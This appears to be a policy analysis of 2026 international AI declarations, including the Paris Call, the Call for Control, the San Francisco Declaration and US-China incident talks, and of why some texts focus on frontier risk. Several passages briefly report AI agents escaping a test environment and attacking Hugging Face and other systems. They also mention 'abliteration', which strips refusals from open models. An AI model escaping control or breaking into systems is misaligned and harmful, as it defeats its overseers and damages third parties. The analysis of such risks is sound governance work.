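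The 21 September list does not include the United States, China, Britain or France. Other leaders may have joined since, because the organisers left the Call open and do not seem to have published a later list. There is no public sign that France joined, but Macron supported the main idea. In late September, after meeting Pope Leo XIV, he called for an international AI organisation, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Макрон иска създаване на международна организация за контрол на изкуствения интелект*. He said everyone was responsible for keeping the best models out of the hands of a few people who would decide for all humanity, and for preventing a loss of control. The left-wing politician Jean-Luc Mélenchon, who rarely agrees with Macron, praised him for taking the same position as the Pope, China and 20 other countries.

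UN Secretary-General António Guterres also welcomed the Call. On 23 September, two days after its launch, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting on AI (Associated Press, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...*, September 2026). The Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, which the General Assembly generally cannot. But the United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions, so it could impose rules on frontier AI only if neither objected.

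### The evaluation framework in the Paris Call

Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The roughly 50 participants, many of whom joined by video, included Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

The signatories of the Paris Call credit five earlier efforts with laying the groundwork: the G7's Hiroshima Process, the companies' commitments in Seoul, the Évian meeting, the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control. They do not mention the Bletchley Declaration, the New Delhi Declaration or the statement from France's own 2025 summit. The Paris Call thus draws on earlier diplomacy about frontier AI and leaves out the broader texts, although its opening sentence still calls for AI that is "useful, and widely available to all".

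The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) contains three sets of commitments. The first is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, using shared technical standards, tools and methods that keep up with the models' abilities. The signatories want the framework to focus on misuse, such as cyberattacks or help with weapons of mass destruction, and on the models' growing independence or misalignment, including loss of control.

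The signatories say the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science could help make test results comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions. The network grew out of the network of safety institutes that leaders proposed in Seoul. Relying on this network saves governments from founding a new body, but they do not promise it any money or staff.

The signatories also promise a public repository of non-sensitive findings in a standard format. It "could" include test protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results. But the findings that matter most for catastrophic risk are often the most sensitive. No government will publish exactly how a model helped a tester design a pathogen, so the repository will probably contain more about methods than about the worst results.

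### What developers and governments promised about accountability

The second set of commitments is about responsibility. All signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards throughout a model's life, under the oversight of national authorities and with independent evaluation. This is the firmest wording in the Paris Call, but it applies only to standards that the competent national authorities have established or recognised, so companies have nothing to comply with where an authority has no such standards.

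Developers of frontier models also make promises of their own:

- They will disclose what their models can do, where they fall short and what risks are known.
- They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators where this is appropriate and proportionate to the risk.
- They will have fail-safe mechanisms to restrict, pause or shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use.
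- They will work on a clear governance structure, with defined responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight.

The promise on evaluation is weaker than the request in the Call for Control, where the leaders asked for mandatory testing and enough access for evaluators. The Paris version adds "as appropriate" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could argue that its current arrangements are already sufficient. Before the Paris meeting, Ramos asked how anyone would select the "embedded evaluators" that Amodei proposed to place inside AI companies. Her question also applies to the Paris promise, because the signatories did not define a qualified or independent evaluator.

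The shutdown promise goes further than the Call for Control in one important way, by covering training and internal use. Most rules for AI products take effect only when a company releases a model, so they would miss a case like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were still in a test environment. However, the promise is only to have a shutdown mechanism, and the signatories do not specify when a developer must use it. The promise also covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes copies of open-weight models that other people run.

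The signatories address open models separately and cautiously. They acknowledge the risk when people remove or bypass safeguards, for example by "abliteration", which edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. They add that any response should preserve the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety. Companies such as Mistral AI and Hugging Face probably would not have signed without some such compromise, since open models are central to their work.

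Policymakers recognise that the law must make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Ramos had argued that the Hugging Face episode raised fundamental questions of liability and redress. The Paris signatories accept that these questions need answers, which would also give companies legal certainty. They do not say whether the developer, the operator or the user should pay.

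### Reporting serious incidents

The third set of commitments covers early warning. Signatories promise to share information and report incidents, and they call rapid alert systems "essential" to stop one failure from causing others. These systems are to build on existing arrangements, particularly in cybersecurity. Warnings could pass between companies and governments, between governments, or directly between companies.

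Organisations classify incidents differently. If one company logs an agent's escape from its test environment as a software bug and another calls it a control failure, a government that counts their reports will get a misleading total. The signatories therefore "recognize the value" of agreeing on a common classification. They also want to share "material precursor signals of serious harm", which would include near misses, such as an agent's failed escape attempt.

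Governments commit to providing secure and confidential channels for employees and others to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This could be one of the more useful promises in the text, because outsiders often have no other way to learn what happens during training. The signatories are much more hesitant about a permanent international body than the leaders behind the Call for Control. They recognise the value of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

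### Which countries and companies signed in Paris

Published lists of the signatories differ because governments kept signing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), released on 9 November, lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The statement was marked as open to new endorsements and "being updated". The Dutch government's list from the next morning adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Press reports of six countries therefore matched the earlier list, and nine is the better figure for 10 November.

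The Canadian list has ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list has all of these except Sakana AI, a Japanese company, which may have withdrawn or been left out by mistake. The Canadian list also includes four research and civil society organisations, among them LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded, and the French institute Ifri, while the Dutch list has only governments and companies.

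In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and in the Dutch version, participants want urgent results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian version omits "and verification", perhaps because Canada published a slightly earlier draft. The commitments do not depend on this phrase.

Five of the nine countries on the Paris list of 10 November had also endorsed the Call for Control. The other 15 countries that endorsed it, including Germany, Australia, Singapore and Kenya, were not on the list. Bletchley also had far more countries, with 28. But no company signed the Bletchley Declaration or the Call for Control, while in Paris some of the developers with the most capable models promised to act.

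Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), and neither did xAI or any Chinese developer. Several signatories, such as the video software company Synthesia, do not build the most capable general-purpose models, so the number of signatures overstates how much of the frontier the Paris Call covers.

Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement of 2025, partly because it thought the text neglected national security. Signing the Paris Call was consistent with that complaint, because the call covers weapons and cyberattacks. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and planned to make AI a prominent part of the country's 2027 G20 presidency. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges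 on risk assessment but stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, so they have made promises to foreign governments that their own government has not endorsed.

### Would existing law be faster, and does the Paris Call have any force?

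AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that researches and campaigns on automated decision-making, objected that enforcing existing law would be faster. This is a good argument in the European Union, where the AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Regulators there already have legal duties to enforce, while the Paris signatories still have to build their common framework.

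AlgorithmWatch's argument is weaker for countries without such a law, and for those whose citizens might be harmed by a model that a company trains and runs elsewhere. EU enforcement will not by itself get an incident report to the government of Sierra Leone. The two approaches are also compatible, because the Paris signatories promise to comply with whatever standards national authorities set. The real danger that AlgorithmWatch's objection raises is that officials might spend their limited time on new texts and neglect existing rules.

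CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the Paris Call lacked enforcement power, according to Stanciuc, who also noted that it contains no shared limits on risk. The signatories cite the Seoul commitments as groundwork, but the Paris Call does not repeat the companies' promise to stop in extreme cases or replace their separate thresholds with a common one. It also sets no timetable or penalties. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* added that it was unclear how effective the commitments could be without the United States and China.

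Macron presented the result more positively, writing on X after the meeting that he had obtained commitments from everyone on independent and public evaluation, sharing alerts and making developers responsible. That answers the charge that the meeting was only talk, but not the complaint about force. A better defence is that a common framework for evaluation has to come before shared limits, because governments cannot enforce a limit that each laboratory measures in its own way. Takaichi's remark about different approaches also suggests that a text with fixed limits would have attracted fewer signatories. Both points would be more persuasive if the signatories had set a date for finishing the framework.

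### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November, six days after the Paris meeting, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the minerals, energy, chips and data centres that AI depends on. Seven countries founded it in December 2025, and 25 had signed its main declaration by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington.

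The San Francisco signatories want to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. According to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, transport, energy and communications networks behind AI supply chains. The participants also resolved to set up working groups, and the five proposed would cover pro-innovation policy; adoption of AI in key sectors; supply chains; "safe harbors" and security hubs; and security and resilience.

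The declaration uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where others would write "artificial intelligence". A footnote explains that the two terms mean the same thing to some participants. Readers could easily mistake it for a declaration about systems far beyond human ability.

Security here mostly means keeping technology away from rivals and keeping supplies flowing. The signatories mention "misuse" of sensitive technologies as a possible risk to national security, but they promise no model tests, shutdown mechanisms or reports of escaped agents. Protecting chips and model weights from theft helps with catastrophic risk, since a thief would be unlikely to keep the developer's safeguards, but it doesn't help when a model's owner fails to control it.

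It is also not a broad-principles declaration, because it leaves out fairness, human rights and access for poorer countries. An earlier Pax Silica text is closer to that category. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported that nearly three dozen countries committed in June 2026 to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

| Governments | Call for Control (21 September) | Paris Call (list of 10 November) | San Francisco Declaration (15 November) |
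|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Yes |
| Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, European Commission | Yes | No | No |
| Japan, United Kingdom | No | Yes | Yes |
| France, Sierra Leone | No | Yes | No |
| India, Israel, Qatar, South Korea, United States | No | No | Yes |
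| China | No | No | No |

Half of the San Francisco signatories had therefore joined one of the two frontier texts. They evidently did not think they had to choose between controlling frontier models and working with Washington on supply chains. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission planned to sign the San Francisco text the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. If the Netherlands signed, it became the first country to back all three texts.

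China objected to the approach. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings, according to the American broadcaster VOA (2026). The State Department had said when it launched Pax Silica that the initiative was not meant to isolate any one country, but China was likely to read a text about denying technology to "hostile actors" differently.

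### The American and Chinese talks on AI incidents

The United States and China dealt with frontier risk mainly through bilateral talks. At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

The channel is supposed to stop an accident or misunderstanding from turning into a national security crisis. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A quick message from Washington could prevent that if Beijing believed it, so the two governments would need some trust and a way to check the facts.

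Trump set limits from the start, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" because his country was at least a year ahead. A warning channel can work under those conditions, but joint rules on development would be much harder because each side would have to show the other something about its most advanced systems.

Shortly before the leaders met again, Bessent said the two sides would work out ways to warn each other about safety problems and to share methods of testing advanced AI. According to VOA, Reuters reported that the emergency mechanism Bessent had discussed with Vice Premier He Lifeng in September was not yet operational, and that communication had so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Such contact is unreliable because the officials may be asleep, travelling or out of office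 when an incident begins.

On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* explained that the aim was to stop Chinese companies from using American AI chips through data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. The leaders behind the Call for Control had used almost the same words two months earlier.

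The meeting produced little that anyone can check. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that both sides pledged more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account, but announced no major breakthrough. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The White House had not published its own account by the time of CNA's analysis on 20 November, so only the Chinese account supports the AI pledge. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

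These talks include the two governments with authority over most leading developers, whereas the Paris Call includes some of the developers themselves. OpenAI's promise in Paris would apply if another swarm escaped from the company. If one escaped from Google or a Chinese laboratory, other governments would have no comparable promise to cite, and only Washington and Beijing would learn of the escape through a working channel between them.

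### A European text on competitiveness in December

European leaders discussed AI again at a conference in Paris on 2–3 December, but the subject was competitiveness. Macron, the Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten and the leaders of Germany, Sweden, Finland and Croatia signed a commitment with eight companies, including Mistral AI, Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. The companies promised joint projects on computing capacity, chip design and industrial AI. The French presidency estimated that these could add as much as €150 billion a year to the European economy by 2030–2035.

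France, Finland and the Netherlands had signed the Paris Call less than a month before. Macron now said Europeans had "no other choice" than to accelerate (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026). Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, who had endorsed the Call for Control, cited US and Chinese restrictions on access to advanced technologies over the past year as a reason.

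## Why do some declarations concentrate on frontier risk and others on broad principles?

Governments give reasons for the declarations they write and sign, but a stated reason is not always the one that decided the outcome. Another way to look for causes is to compare the texts and see which features go together. Seven texts since 2023 lend themselves to this:

| Text | Signatories | United States | China | Singles out frontier AI | Gravest harm named |
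|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | In one sentence | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Severe risks: help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight |
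| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No | Risks to "information integrity" |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 89 countries and two organisations | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the president of the European Commission | No | No | Yes | "Serious risks to safety and security" |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 countries, plus companies | No | No | Yes | Loss of control, cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction |

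Some of the counts are uncertain. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration later, and CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs behind the Paris statement of 2025, one more than the Canadian list. For the Paris Call, Canada listed six countries and the Netherlands nine. All nine probably signed, since the Government of the Netherlands states that they did and Global News also names Japan among the endorsers. But the Dutch list might only record who attended, because all nine took part in the meeting, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*, and 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes Britain joining a call without mentioning a signature. With either number, the Paris Call has the fewest governments of the seven.

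### The host's agenda

If the host decides what a declaration is about, the subject should change when the host changes and otherwise stay the same. The declarations from Bletchley, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi fit the first half of that prediction. Britain planned a meeting on frontier safety, France and India planned wider ones, and each declaration matched its host's plan. Hosts can bring this about because they set the programme, choose the guests and usually write the first draft.

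For Paris, there is evidence of what the host wanted apart from the declaration itself, which avoids the circularity of inferring it from the text alone. Macron used the 2025 summit to promote France as a site for AI data centres, with nuclear energy to spare, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet. Ursula von der Leyen called the event "the third summit on AI safety", although "safety" was not in its title. The declaration followed the host's idea of the meeting rather than hers. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025), whose government signed the declaration, described it as focused on "the inclusive governance of AI".

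The second half of the prediction fails. Macron hosted both Paris texts, 21 months apart, and the first leaves out frontier AI while the second is almost entirely about it. The two Seoul texts came out on consecutive days under the same pair of hosts, yet only the ministers named severe risks. One could reasonably answer that hosts change their minds or want different texts for different purposes, but then something else has to explain why France changed its mind.

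According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Stubb and Støre made the Call for Control, an appeal to keep the most advanced models under humanity's control, and other leaders joined it. Leaders who disagreed could decline to join, so Stubb and Støre had less need to compromise than a summit host who wants every participant to sign.

### The size of the group

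A larger group might have to settle for a vaguer text. Political scientists describe this as a trade-off between breadth (the number of members) and depth. In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined depth as how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They argued that states often comply with agreements because the agreements require little of them, so a good compliance record can be misleading.

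When several countries must all accept a common rule, the most reluctant one sets its level. Suppose three countries are negotiating how long outsiders should get to test a model before its release. The first would accept up to twelve weeks, the second eight and the third only two. All three can agree on two weeks at most, but the first two could agree on eight if they left the third out.

Michael Gilligan, another political scientist, argued in 2004 that this trade-off does not hold in general. It arises in the example because all three countries have to follow the same rule. If each could promise its own level, the third could join with two weeks of testing and the others could still promise twelve and eight. Most AI declarations work like this, because they leave policy to each government. But letting countries set different levels is less attractive for frontier AI than for many other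 subjects, because a company could release its model first in the country that requires two weeks, and people elsewhere could soon be using it or be harmed by its misuse.

The seven texts roughly fit the trade-off when judged by subject. The two that omit frontier AI had the most signatories, 60 and 91, while the four that concentrate on it had between 9 and 29. The Seoul Declaration is the exception. Its eleven signatories, mostly rich democracies, named no grave harm, yet a day later a group more than twice as large adopted the Ministerial Statement, which describes models that escape oversight as well as weapons.

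Texts outside the table also break the pattern. The eleven BRICS members wrote a broad statement in 2025, so small groups do not always choose frontier risk. UNESCO's 193 members agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, a stricter rule than any in the Bletchley Declaration.

A declaration's subject is also a poor measure of its depth. Governments can discuss catastrophe without promising anything, and they can make demanding promises on ordinary subjects such as privacy. Depth also depends on each country's starting point. In the Paris Call, governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which would require a lot of change in a country with no such protection but almost none in one that has had it for years.

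### How Bletchley named catastrophic harm with both powers on board

The Bletchley Declaration suggests that a large, divided group can agree on grave risks. Its signatories included the United States and China, and they used stronger language than the much smaller groups that issued declarations in 2026. Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call contains the word "catastrophic".

The signatories could agree on such language largely because they asked so little of each other. They agreed to identify shared risks, develop their "respective" policies, support a research network and meet again. None of this required China to show its models to foreign officials or the United States to restrain American companies. If the Declaration had obliged governments to stop any model with the "potential" for catastrophic harm, they would probably have spent months arguing about what "potential" covered.

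Britain left the testing of models before release, a more intrusive subject, for the smaller meeting without China the next day. In effect, it sought breadth in the Declaration and a little more depth in a separate text. The Bletchley Declaration required governments to change little, so it fits the predicted trade-off between breadth and depth unless naming a grave harm counts as a deep commitment.

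### Why a campaign left out "extinction"

Strong wording can still deter signatories. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 public appeal, urged governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. It warns of engineered pandemics, widespread disinformation, mass unemployment, systematic human rights violations and growing difficulty in keeping "meaningful human control". It does not mention extinction. The organisers said they hesitated over the word and left it out because they thought it would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. They considered loss of control more concrete for policymakers and saw it as the step before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction.

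This is good evidence of how people write a text when they want many signatures, but weaker evidence of what governments would accept. The organisers relied on advice and on early reactions from signatories, and did not report comparing two versions. They also addressed their appeal to governments, whereas a declaration needs governments to agree with one another. Even so, none of the seven texts in the table mentions extinction either, although Sunak had quoted a warning about it days before the Bletchley summit.

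The organisers gave up a word but still demanded that the red lines have "robust enforcement mechanisms". At Bletchley, governments accepted a strong word in a text that left out such demands. Drafters can therefore make a text easier to sign by softening its language or by removing demands, and a reader who looks only for alarming language will misjudge how much the signatories have promised.

### Countries with frontier developers

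Having frontier developers could make a government either more or less likely to support declarations on frontier risk. It might know more about the dangers and have the power to act on them, in which case it would likely lead on these declarations. Or it might want to protect a valuable industry, and would then likely stay out and leave other countries to ask for rules.

Having frontier developers is a poor predictor of whether a country endorses a frontier text. The United States and China have most of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, yet neither signed a frontier text in 2026. Iceland, Moldova and Kenya, which have no frontier developers, all endorsed the Call for Control. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he and Stubb had launched the call in response to concerns from representatives of AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international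 body to oversee AI development* (2026). Governments can evidently take up the concerns of developers in other countries.

The second version fits the autumn of 2026 better, but it explains earlier cases less well. The United States signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which governments planned to work on thresholds that would apply mainly to American models. It then refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement, which contained no demands on frontier developers. The refusal therefore cannot have been meant to protect American companies from safety rules, although the administration may have objected to other parts of the text on their behalf.

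France, Britain and Canada are harder to classify. Mistral AI is French, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Cohere is Canadian, but not everyone would call Mistral and Cohere frontier developers. France and Britain had not endorsed the Call for Control at its launch, but they signed the Paris Call, which acknowledges the benefits of open models and was also signed by Mistral. Canada endorsed both texts, so the three countries don't show a consistent preference for texts that a national developer can accept. According to Global News, Canada had announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere shortly before the Paris meeting, which gave it more reason than most to protect its company.

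### Recent incidents

Leaders may also focus on frontier risk when something has just gone wrong and return to broader aims in quieter times. The Call for Control is the clearest example. Its endorsers referred to recent break-ins by AI systems, and cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* attributes the initiative to reports about the worrying abilities of new systems. The New Delhi declaration also fits this pattern, since governments endorsed it months before the summer's breaches.

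The two Paris texts are the most useful comparison because France hosted both meetings under the same president. The Hugging Face attack and the breaches by Anthropic's models happened between the two meetings, but France also changed the format, from a summit of more than a thousand people in 2025 to a meeting of about 50 in 2026. American restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models had also given Macron a new reason to want a say in how governments handle frontier AI.

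Bletchley fits the incident explanation less well. The Logic traced the summit, and the wave of concern behind it, to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, when much of the public first knowingly encountered advanced AI. That was a product launch, not an accident. At the summit, Donelan acknowledged that there was no consensus on how, when or even whether the risks would materialise. Counting any surprising advance as an incident would not distinguish Bletchley from the 2025 Paris summit, which also followed plenty of them.

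Expert warnings did not put frontier risk into the 2025 summit's declaration. The first International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio coordinated, came out a week before the summit, and CSIS judged that frontier models' capabilities and risks had increased enormously since Bletchley. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign a statement it considered vague. Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". Governments may find a break-in more persuasive than a forecast because they can respond to a break-in without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

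National leaders also point to incidents in their own countries. On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and keep humans in control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that he cited a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, as a reason to step up protection in Britain. But governments can draw different conclusions from the same events. The San Francisco signatories met six days after the Paris Call, following the same summer's events, and wrote mainly about supply chains.

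### Changes of government

In the United States, the Biden administration signed the Bletchley Declaration and both Seoul texts, while the second Trump administration has signed neither of the 2026 frontier texts. This is consistent with the idea that a government's politics determine which subject it favours.

Who was president helps to explain why the United States stopped signing frontier texts, but its decisions on two broad texts depended on what they said. According to CSIS, the Trump administration agreed with Macron's decision to play down risks and stress opportunity and investment, yet it refused to sign his declaration, reportedly because of some of its wording. A year later it endorsed the New Delhi text.

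Outside the United States, the link is weaker. France's focus changed under the same president. Canada changed prime ministers between the two Paris texts and signed both. BetaKit reported that Justin Trudeau used the 2025 summit to ask for guardrails and for benefits that would reach everyone, not just a handful of "oligarchs". His successor, Mark Carney, endorsed both frontier texts of 2026.

In Britain, a new prime minister did coincide with a new approach. In *'Rise to this moment'*, Stan (2026) reported that Burnham's first UN speech included plans for an AI defence partnership with the United States and a push through the G20 for global AI rules, which Trump rejects. The push for global rules counts against the suspicion that Britain simply follows Washington on AI. But Burnham gave the speech after the summer's breaches, and his predecessor might have responded to them in much the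 same way.

### Competition between the United States and China

Rivalry leads to the more specific prediction that the two powers should sign the same text only when it requires very little, because neither should want to limit its own developers unless the other does the same. Both signed at Bletchley and in New Delhi, where governments accepted few duties, but neither signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call, which would apply independent evaluation to the companies that the two governments most want to succeed.

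The main exception is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which the United States agreed to work on risk thresholds even though China did not sign. The promise to develop proposals "for consideration" may have required nothing of Washington, but it is hard to find an AI declaration that would have required much. Rivalry alone also cannot explain the change since 2023, because the two countries were already competing over AI when they both signed at Bletchley.

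A government that refuses to sign a declaration may still be concerned about the risks. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by officials and technical experts in both countries and found concern about loss of control on both sides. One Chinese technical standard, for instance, requires providers of generative AI to be cautious about models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that such views exist but not how common they are.

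China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. Three years later, the Call for Control asked UN members to explore much the same thing. China's absence from the list of leaders behind the Call is therefore unlikely to reflect a simple objection to the idea of an institution. China may not have wanted one with powers of verification, or it may have been unwilling to join without the United States. It is also unclear whether the organisers approached Beijing.

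### The development priorities of poorer countries

Most poorer countries have more immediate uses for a declaration on AI than setting rules for models they do not build. If their priorities decide the subject, declarations with many poorer signatories should be broad, and declarations on frontier risk should have few poorer signatories. The Paris statement of 2025 and the New Delhi Declaration fit the first prediction, since both are broad and have many poorer signatories.

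Several African governments have endorsed texts on frontier risk. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Kenya and South Africa endorsed the Call for Control, and Sierra Leone is on the Dutch list for the Paris Call. Nigeria and South Africa are missing from the New Delhi list, although that text offered them the most on access and skills. They may just not have got around to endorsing it, but their record is hard to reconcile with the idea that African governments want broad texts instead of frontier ones.

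Poorer countries may have influenced the frontier texts in a different way, by getting clauses on access added. The Bletchley Declaration, the Call for Control and the Paris Call all mention access. These clauses may have been added to persuade countries such as Kenya or South Africa to sign, or they may equally have been there from the first draft. Only the drafting records would show which.

Access to AI also concerns countries that are not poor. Wasil and Durgin found that China's public statements strongly emphasized equal access, including the line that "no country should be left behind". China signed both texts that leave out frontier AI but only one of the other five. That record is about as consistent with a real preference for access as with rivalry with the United States, and China may have both motives.

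### Which explanations the cases cannot separate

Seven texts are very few for testing seven explanations. The texts are also not independent, because many governments signed several of them and drafters borrow from earlier documents. In addition, the suspected causes tend to occur together.

For Paris in 2025 and New Delhi, the effect of the host's agenda cannot be separated from the effects of the group's size and the needs of poorer countries. Each host wanted a wide agenda and invited a wide range of governments, many of them from developing countries. CSIS notes that people from about 30 countries attended the British summit and people from more than 100 attended the Paris one. France's broad statement may have resulted from having so many governments in the room, or France may have invited so many because it already wanted a broad statement.

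The focus of the 2026 frontier texts is similarly hard to attribute to one cause. They were issued after serious incidents by small groups that did not include the United States or China. The incidents may have persuaded governments to act, but it may also have been easier to write about loss of control without two powers that might have objected. The content may also have kept the groups small. The President of the Republic of Finland invited further endorsements of a text that was already finished, so a government that found it too demanding would not have joined. In that case, the trade-off between breadth and depth would still apply, but through governments' decisions about whether to join rather than through compromises over the wording.

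The format may matter as well. A summit normally ends with a joint statement, so governments have to agree on a text even if they agree on little else. Stubb and Støre did not have to produce a statement unless enough leaders supported their idea. The pressure to produce a statement could explain some of the vagueness of the Paris and New Delhi texts, even if governments cared just as much about frontier risk.

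A better test may come in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He has proposed four guardrails: people should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should have reason to trust that AI is a force for good.

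The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa, so Britain will be seeking a frontier text from a group in which rivalry and development priorities both matter. If all the members accept independent checks on their developers, it will be hard to argue that competition between the United States and China rules out such commitments. If they accept only the fourth guardrail, that could reflect rivalry, the group's diversity or the priorities of its poorer members, and researchers would need the negotiating drafts to tell which mattered most.

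## Have the declarations changed what governments and companies do?

International declarations on AI have led to new institutions, supplied wording for several laws and prompted some companies to publish safety plans. It is much harder to show that any of them made a government or company do something it did not already want to do. The frontier-focused texts have the more visible results, including an international scientific report and safety frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies that promised them. They also have the clearest failure, because governments never set the risk thresholds they planned in Seoul. The broad-principles texts have had most of their effect on legal definitions and at the United Nations. The texts of autumn 2026 are too recent to judge.

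### Why effects are hard to trace

Governments and companies often sign declarations that commit them to what they already planned to do. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, and that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Two months later, both companies signed the Paris Call, which includes a promise to support independent evaluation. If outside evaluators are working in both companies in 2027, it will be hard to attribute much of that to the Paris Call.

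Several texts also call for testing models before release. Companies promised to do this in their July 2023 commitments to the White House, and governments asked for it in the G7's Hiroshima code and at Bletchley. A company that tested its models in 2025 could have been following any of these, or just trying to avoid an embarrassing launch.

Compliance scores don't show whether a declaration changed what a government did. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto gives each member +1 for fully keeping a promise, 0 for partly keeping it and −1 for failing to act. It averages the scores and converts them to a percentage, so an average of +0.5 becomes 75 per cent. A government that would have founded an AI institute anyway gets the same +1 as one that founded it because of the promise.

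Better evidence would be a body that exists because signatories asked for it, a law that copies a declaration's wording, or a company that kept a promise by its deadline. Timing also helps rule out some changes, since a declaration cannot have caused one that came before it.

### The Safety Report and the UN's panel

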